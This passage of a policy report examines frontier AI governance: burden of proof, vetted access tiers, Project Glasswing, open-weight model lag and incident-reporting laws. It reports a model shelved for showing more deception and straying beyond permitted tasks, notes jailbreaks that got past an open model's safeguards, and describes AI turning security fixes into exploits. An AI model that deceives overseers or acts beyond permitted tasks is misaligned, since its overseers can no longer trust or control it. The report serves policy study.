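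The dispute was about the sentence that connected the rating to the safeguards, not about a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had written that sentence, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its condition. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance contract against the insurer that drafted it. Where the law requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, as California's now does, regulators could likewise read ambiguous terms against the developer, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

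In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

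A capability limit would not necessarily have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because the problem was the model's behavior, not its capabilities. A safety case would have stopped it if the case had included the claim that the model stays within its instructions. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes enforce a rule to its own disadvantage, but weaker evidence that self-imposed rules are enough, because customers don't want a deceptive model either, and a company under more commercial pressure might have set a lower standard.

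### Who has to prove what

Each of these rules works best when the evidence is clear, and it often isn't. The outcome can then depend on who has the burden of proof, even when both sides accept the same test result. Suppose a rule allows a jailbreak success rate of at most 1%, and testers have failed in all 50 of their attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%, so the test doesn't show whether the safeguard meets the limit. If the developer must prove that the safeguard is good enough, it has to wait, perhaps until another 250 attempts have failed, but it can launch now if officials must prove that the safeguard is inadequate.

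Many governments have not decided who bears the burden of proof. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, lists the definition of acceptable risk and safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation. In the United States, developers can generally launch unless someone stops them. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence does not show that Anthropic plans to be careless. But under a rule that required a safety case, it would be hard to justify letting a company launch a model whose behavior it could not adequately verify.

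The Fable order reversed the usual burden of proof without warning. In its June statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company then had to satisfy officials before it could restore the model.

It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof. Officials should have to show that a model is over a capability threshold, because otherwise they could delay a harmless product on suspicion alone. Once they have, the developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, because it has the model, the usage records and the staff who built the classifiers. If officials must act before they have good evidence, the restriction should be short, and they should have to produce the evidence before extending it.

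This division works less well for loss of control, where neither side can yet prove much. A developer that had to prove its model would never undermine human control might never release one, while officials who had to prove that it would might succeed only after an accident. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the law of ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, under which whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm even if they were careful. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had made a mistake, so developers would have a reason to be cautious even about risks that nobody can measure. But that incentive weakens when the possible damage is greater than the company could pay for.

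## Access controls: who may use a model, and when

A developer can apply different safeguards to the same model for different users. This is especially useful in cybersecurity, where a hospital's security team and a criminal may both want to know how to exploit the same flaw. If the developer can tell them apart, it can help the security team without helping the criminal.

### What a developer opens, to whom and at what stage

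*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access in terms of which part of a model a developer makes available, what people may do with that part, and who may do it.

The narrowest access lets users see only the model's answers. A developer can also offer fine-tuning on its own servers, which lets customers retrain the model on their own examples without getting the weights. Customers might train away the model's refusals, but the developer can inspect their examples and withdraw the retrained model. The widest access is to the weights, and once people have downloaded them, the developer no longer knows who is using the model or for what.

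Kembery and colleagues recommend testing a model separately under each kind of access. A model that resists jailbreaks when users can only send it messages might fail once they can fine-tune it or read its internal reasoning.

Access usually widens in steps, from the developer's staff to outside testers, then trusted partners and finally the public. Trusted partners are organisations that may use a model before the public, usually to find and repair weaknesses. In a staged release, the developer decides at each step whether to admit the next, larger group. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, when it was worried about disinformation. Stages offer little protection if the developer will go on to the next one whatever happens. Kembery and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their conditions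 for widening access, narrowing it again or not releasing a model at all.

### What each control can stop

A partner programme gives access only to named organisations. This stops an attacker who has no connection to a partner, but not a partner's employee who misuses a legitimate account.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they give investigators someone to look for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the checks for security professionals who want fewer blocks on their work. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks don't establish what an applicant intends, and a criminal could pay someone with a clean record to apply.

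Use limits restrict what approved customers can do. By default, members of Anthropic's programme may work only on their own organisation's systems. The two higher tiers allow at most 75 and 25 users per organisation. At least every seven days, members of the lowest tier must replace the digital keys that give their software access, so a stolen key soon stops working. Limits on volume can also slow distillation, which requires a huge number of answers. In *Cut Off*, an essay on the future of access to frontier AI, Leicht expects developers to tighten identity checks and default access because of distillation.

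Routing sends a risky request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The user still gets some help, but the control fails if the classifier does not recognise the request as risky.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 50 hacking tasks at different levels of access. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, Defense Access, they blocked 46. In the next, Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. For tasks like these, the protection in the Red Team tier therefore comes almost entirely from vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

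Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can monitor use, though some organisations have an exemption for internal work. It can then look for patterns over weeks and close an account, but an attacker keeps whatever the model produced before then. Capable attackers do get accounts on ordinary services. RUSI cites Anthropic's description of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

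All these controls run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights avoids them all. To guard against this, a developer can encrypt the weights, give few employees access to them and limit how much data can leave the servers. Leicht warns that many countries outside the United States have not begun to secure their data centres against this kind of theft, which is a problem for allies that want American companies to run models on their territory.

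### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of early access for defenders. The launch partners for Mythos Preview in April included the big cloud companies, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

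The partners used Mythos to search their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks. Anthropic also searched open-source software and found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

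By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that no public record includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

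Outsiders can check the open-source work more closely, and its results are less impressive. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

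The comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to the software's maintainers. By September it had reported about 2,560 to them, and the ledger listed 202 of those, or about 8%, as fixed. The ledger may be incomplete, since Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes at the time. Even with 421 fixes, roughly five out of six reported flaws were still open.

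Claude also seems to overstate the severity of the flaws. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That could be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because the programme repaired the dangerous ones in time.

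In October, when it announced new programmes for infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### The case for a head start

The argument for letting defenders use a model first depends on three premises: defenders learn about flaws before attackers do, they can fix those flaws before attackers catch up, and no unauthorized person gains access in the meantime.

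Glasswing partners clearly learned of many flaws that nobody had reported before. It is less certain how far ahead of attackers this put them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a close rival, was already public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If that is right, attackers with ordinary models could have started looking for flaws at the same time.

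The first user in the federal review is the US government, which may also have mixed motives. The NSA is among the agencies in charge, and Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency with a private stock of unpatched flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so that it can use those flaws before anyone fixes them. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to require officials to report the flaws they discover during a review.

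There is strong evidence that companies can make timely repairs to software they control. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own code, repaired more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a public model weaker than Mythos.

Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have a harder time. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Mythos, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Users then have to install the patch, and by convention researchers wait about 45 days after it appears before they publish the details. Together, the two periods take roughly two months for a single flaw, even if the maintainer starts work immediately. The partners for GPT-5.6 had 13 days. A stage that short might let a large company protect its own services, but it would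 do little for everyone else who depends on open-source code.

More model access does not remove this bottleneck. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can pay for Claude to draft repairs, but people still have to check them, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. In a letter published by Representative Latta's office, House members ask the National Cyber Director to plan for large numbers of reports and to consider government help with checking and patching. They also want more trusted defenders to have access, which would make such help more necessary.

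The third premise failed on the first day, when unauthorised users from a private forum got into Mythos. Leaks also become more likely as a programme grows. If each of n partners independently has a probability p of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For illustration, if p is 1%, that chance is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200, roughly the number in Glasswing after June. But a programme with too few partners leaves most of the software that people depend on unchecked.

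If access to a hosted model leaks, the developer can quickly end it by closing the account. Anthropic also holds about 30,000 unpublished findings, and a leak of those would be worse because a thief could keep exploiting any real flaws among them until someone repaired each one.

These premises fit hospitals and power companies less well than they fit Microsoft or Google. A head start is most useful to an organisation that writes its own software, can patch it quickly and has the staff to keep its account secure. Other organisations may benefit more from funding for the people who repair the software they use.

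### Choosing the partners

In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of American institutions and wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place", Semafor reported. But the public could not see how he had chosen them. Fatimah (2026) wrote the next day in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies would get access. In August, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) still described the partners as undisclosed.

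Anthropic's October programme is a better starting point for a general framework because it has published requirements. The table compares the two and shows what a framework would still need.

| Criterion | Lutnick's list, June | Anthropic's programme, October | What a general framework would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No published requirement | Applicants attest to their own measures, such as secure logins and, in higher tiers, background checks | Checks by someone other than the applicant |
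| Public benefit | No published test | The tier depends on the applicant's security work | Priority for services and software that many people rely on |
| Equal treatment of competitors | Impossible to judge without the names | Published requirements for new applicants, with a separate route for Glasswing members | The same tests for everyone |
| Appeal | No published procedure | A new application after seven days | Written reasons and review by different people |

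Security and public benefit can conflict. A rural hospital, for example, may badly need help but be unable to protect a powerful model from intruders. As a sensible compromise, Anthropic's rules let an approved security firm use Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A framework could include funding for such services for hospitals and water companies without admitting them as partners.

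The programme's approach to equal treatment is mixed. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. But Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest safeguards, while new applicants for that tier must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Security companies that joined Glasswing in April may therefore have an advantage over competitors that apply now.

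Access to a restricted model is commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. OpenAI also vets security researchers and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Both companies can therefore limit misuse while selling an exclusive product. Axios raises the possibility that firms with access will build products that others cannot match. A developer might also favour a large customer over a more important but poorer applicant without admitting it, or perhaps even realising it.

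Handing the choice to the government would replace the commercial temptation with a political one. Protect Democracy cites Wall Street Journal reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes, and that the donors include AI companies and their customers. The group has no evidence that a donation bought anyone early access to a model. It has asked for the names of companies in the August review process. A list of the partners those companies give early access would be just as useful, because outsiders could compare it with a list of donors.

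Anthropic and the US government currently review applications for Specialized Access together. Neither is independent, so that tier is open to favouritism from both. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawn from the private and public sectors might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals. A developer has to be able to cut off a partner immediately when it suspects a leak, but a partner that has built its defences around the model should at least get a prompt hearing afterwards. Anthropic's rules let it narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and they mention no outside review.

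### Nationality as a criterion

Lutnick restricted Fable and Mythos by nationality because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nationality is a poor guide to that risk, since the rule excluded a Canadian nurse and Anthropic's own foreign engineers but would in principle have admitted an American selling access to a foreign spy agency.

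Nationality is also hard to check. Anthropic's identity checks would not have solved the problem in June, because they accept a driving licence, which often does not show citizenship. They also apply only to people who ask for special access. To enforce a nationality rule on a public service, a company would have to collect proof of citizenship from hundreds of millions of people, many of whom have no passport.

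The June clearance partly abandoned nationality as a criterion, since it covered the foreign employees of every institution on the list. The nationality of the institution itself still mattered, however. As far as is known, the list contained only American institutions, and foreign partners had to wait until the controls ended on 30 June. In their August letter, Senator Gillibrand and four colleagues asked how officials would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who pose no security risk.

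The government's November rule on remote access to advanced chips offers an alternative. BIS looks at where a company has its headquarters and who owns or controls it. Data centres covered by the rule have to investigate their customers for links to arms-embargoed countries, including China. A similar rule for models would let a French student in Boston keep using Claude while stopping the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. It would work less well against shell companies with hidden owners or spies with ordinary personal accounts, but it would focus checks on riskier commercial customers instead of every foreigner.

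### Allies that depend on American models

After the June order, European officials and other American allies were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington, Semafor reported. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access to Mythos Preview only at the beginning of June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The order ten days later covered the newer Mythos 5, so it did not necessarily end that access, but it showed how quickly the government could act.

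Allies may also have to wait for reasons other than security. Leicht points out that serving each new user takes scarce computing power, unlike selling another copy of an ordinary program. A developer that is short of chips has to turn some users away, and the US government may want Americans served first. The government might also use access as leverage in trade talks, though this is Leicht's prediction, and he gives no example involving AI models.

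Allies have several ways to protect themselves. RUSI describes European plans for home-grown AI tools and a British industry group that wants to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Leicht doubts that such countries can build their own frontier systems today and would prefer that they bargain. A country could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. A company that broke the contract would lose the energy and be left with an idle data centre. This would give the company a strong reason to lobby against restrictions, but the contract would not excuse it from obeying an American export order, which is the situation that worried allies in June.

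The August text of the US framework is secret, so it is not known whether the framework limits sharing with foreign governments. The executive order does not stop an allied government from being a trusted partner, but an ally might have to wait until the American review ends, or longer if American officials, who help choose the partners, do not pick it. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by about the time of the model's public launch in November, which suggests sharing is not completely banned. But if the British tests began only after launch, they do not show whether allies can get access during the review.

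The EU may decide not to wait, since the AI Act lets the EU AI Office require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. RUSI contrasts this published legal power with the classified threshold in the American order. The EU could legally demand access to a model that US officials had asked its developer not to share.

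## Open-weight and foreign models

Developers can check who users are, limit their accounts and cut off partners only if the model runs on servers they control. None of these measures works once anyone can download the weights, because people who have the file can pass it on even if the developer deletes the original. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) applies the same point to fully open-source models, whose developers, unlike most open-weight developers, also publish the training data and code.

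Safeguards also lose much of their effect once a model can be downloaded. People who run the model themselves can leave out the classifiers and monitoring and train away the refusals, though often they don't need to. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that this Chinese model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

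Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of such models. One Chinese company, Moonshot AI in Beijing, recently released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies elsewhere also publish weights, and their recent releases include Large 4 from Mistral in Paris and Ergo from Amazon.

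### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by how long ago a closed model first did as well as an open one does now. By this measure, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The eight-point gap was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

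The lag in hacking seems to be longer. In July AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. The two teams used different tests, so the later estimate does not show that the gap had widened again.

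Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than either measurement. This open model has roughly caught up with Mythos 5, though OpenAI's best models are now ahead of Mythos 5. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi's weights in early November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by several months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

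The best open models are roughly three to four months behind in general and four to seven months behind in hacking, with somewhat larger gaps on tests that nobody could have trained for.

### Whether the lag makes a framework pointless

Uren and others argue that a framework for closed models achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later. Whether they are right depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities a closed model finds.

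It takes about two months to write a patch for a serious flaw in open-source software and give users time to install it. If open models lag by six months, defenders have to find a flaw in the first four months to get it patched in time. If the lag shrinks to three months, they have only one month.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April so that they would have a head start before similarly capable models arrived. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, in late August, and Fasano and colleagues regard this as the arrival of such models. Barry's measurement suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, because it was six or seven months behind the frontier, which puts it at the level before Mythos. Either way, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unfixed, and more people to write and check repairs would have helped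 more than extra time.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before they ship them to users. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had first spent over $100,000 on experiments and building a realistic test environment. No provider's safeguards stopped them. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after similar spending.

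The convention of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing the details offers less protection than it used to. It depended on few people being able to reconstruct a flaw from its fix, and a cheap open model can now do so in a day or two. Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them.

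A framework for closed models can therefore still be useful in cybersecurity despite the lag, but a restriction without a repair programme would mostly waste the time it gains. In biology, developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than any lag measured so far, so delaying a closed model achieves little if an equally capable open one follows. The more important decision there is whether anyone should publish the weights at all. However, AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other dangers, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

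### The case for open weights

According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued through an open-weight coalition that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that early limits would leave the market to a few closed developers. The companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, but the lower prices of open models support their argument. AISI paid about $85 for a long hacking run with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $1.19 for the same amount of text from DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that got less far. Low prices help both small security teams and criminals.

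Open weights also help defenders who can't get help from closed models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar case against restricting models like Mythos, arguing that small teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs direct access to weights.

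The third argument is independence. A company that runs an open model itself sends no data to the developer and cannot lose access. After the Fable order, foreign governments had good reason to value that. But the independence is incomplete, because a country that relies on downloaded Chinese models still depends on Chinese companies to publish new ones.

Malicious users also get access to closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, uses mostly closed AI to plan attacks. But the developer of a closed model can shut down the accounts if it learns of such use.

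### The August exemption

The White House has not published its reasons for exempting open-weight models from the review. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the framework was aimed at the top American products, which open models did not yet match, and the administration worried that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. 高 reports that two people who attended the August meeting said officials had exempted open models only for the time being.

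The first of these reasons soon weakened. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran that comparison itself, and GLM-5.3 trailed both models on the harder test of building exploits. But a review designed around a clear American lead now had to account for a downloadable model close behind. Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering rules for open models.

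A better defence of the exemption is that covering open models would mostly burden the wrong companies. Officials could pressure Amazon, but they have little influence over Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost three months closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo. If Amazon withheld Ergo, an attacker would download Kimi instead.

This defence fails when an American company wants to publish a model stronger than any already available for download. Such a release would give attackers something new, and nobody could reverse it, whereas officials can restrict a closed model after a mistake, as they did with Fable. Testing beforehand would therefore be most valuable for these open releases, but the review currently leaves them out. A narrower exemption would cover only models no more capable than the best open weights already published. The AI Diffusion Rule used almost the same comparison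 to decide which closed models to leave uncontrolled. Semafor reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models.

### What a framework could still do

Even a foreign model can be tested before its weights are published if its developer offers hosted access first. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their results on 23 July. The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, whereas the best models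 did so in about 20.

Those results gave little reason for alarm, but if they had, the institutes could not have stopped Moonshot. Moonshot's hosting setup also limited which tests the institutes could run. A proper review of an open model would need the weights and should test a version trained not to refuse, since some users will have one soon after release. CAISI did not test such a version of GLM-5.2.

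A developer can also hold back its most dangerous models, permanently or for a while. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was short, about the time a volunteer takes to write one patch. A developer can hold back some models and still publish others openly. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models and offers others only as a service, according to Epoch AI's data.

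Officials could also act on the companies that host open models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most users need a host or rented chips. Hosts could run classifiers and check their customers. The United States has unusual influence over hosting because 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But attackers can rent machines under a false name or in another country, and controls on hosts would help only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

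Limiting training chips is less effective against improvements like GLM-5.3's. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. Z.ai also writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities.

Spending on defence should come first in cybersecurity because it works no matter who built the attacker's model. Any open model that would set a new capability record should also be tested before publication. Rules for hosts would stop careless attackers but few determined ones, so they would be worth adding only if they are cheap.

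### China's rules

Moonshot and Z.ai are subject mainly to Chinese law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to exclude content the state forbids. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material.

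These duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. The 2023 measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to weights that people download abroad. A model could also meet China's censorship requirements and still be very good at breaking into foreign networks.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards cover the publication of weights, Chinese officials could require tests before anyone can download the next Kimi model, a power American officials lack. China has reason to want such tests because criminals can use an open model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, but it may hesitate because open models win its companies users abroad.

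### Shared testing

Governments can test the same open model without anyone's permission, but closed models are harder to share because each institute needs the developer's consent. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, which agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

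Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test results, as American and European drug regulators already do with many factory inspections. Institutes would then not have to repeat each other's work. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a much smaller commitment. The classified American threshold is an obstacle to mutual recognition, because British testers cannot certify that a model falls below a threshold they are not allowed to see. The American and Chinese governments would find it even harder to trust each other's results, though either could test the other's open models itself.

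Political talks on common rules have not got far beyond the idea. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of AI companies discussed with President Trump what OpenAI's Chris Lehane called a global forum for AI standards, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick led meetings there on widening access to advanced models, less than a week after cutting off every foreign user of Fable. His order gave other governments a reason to want common rules, but also to build their own models instead.

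*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, urged the US government to support a more ambitious international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. For that, besides shared tests of finished models, each country would need a way to check that the others had slowed down, including on models they had not released.

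## Enforcement through reporting, audits and penalties

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that bind frontier developers without requiring anyone to approve each model. Developers have to disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents, and they face fines if they don't.

California was the first state to act. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), borrows most of California's definitions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

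The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
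| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and on risks from internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and independent audit | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure |
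| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the state emergency agency also receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
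| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

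Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could therefore leave a serious incident unreported without risking a fine under these laws.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement differs from licensing.

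### Lies, broken promises and outside standards

All four laws penalize missing or false disclosures. In the three states, a developer breaks the law by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The states also penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. Before 2026, such a framework was only a promise. SB 53 was in force by the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so California's attorney general could ask a court to decide whether a large developer had followed its framework.

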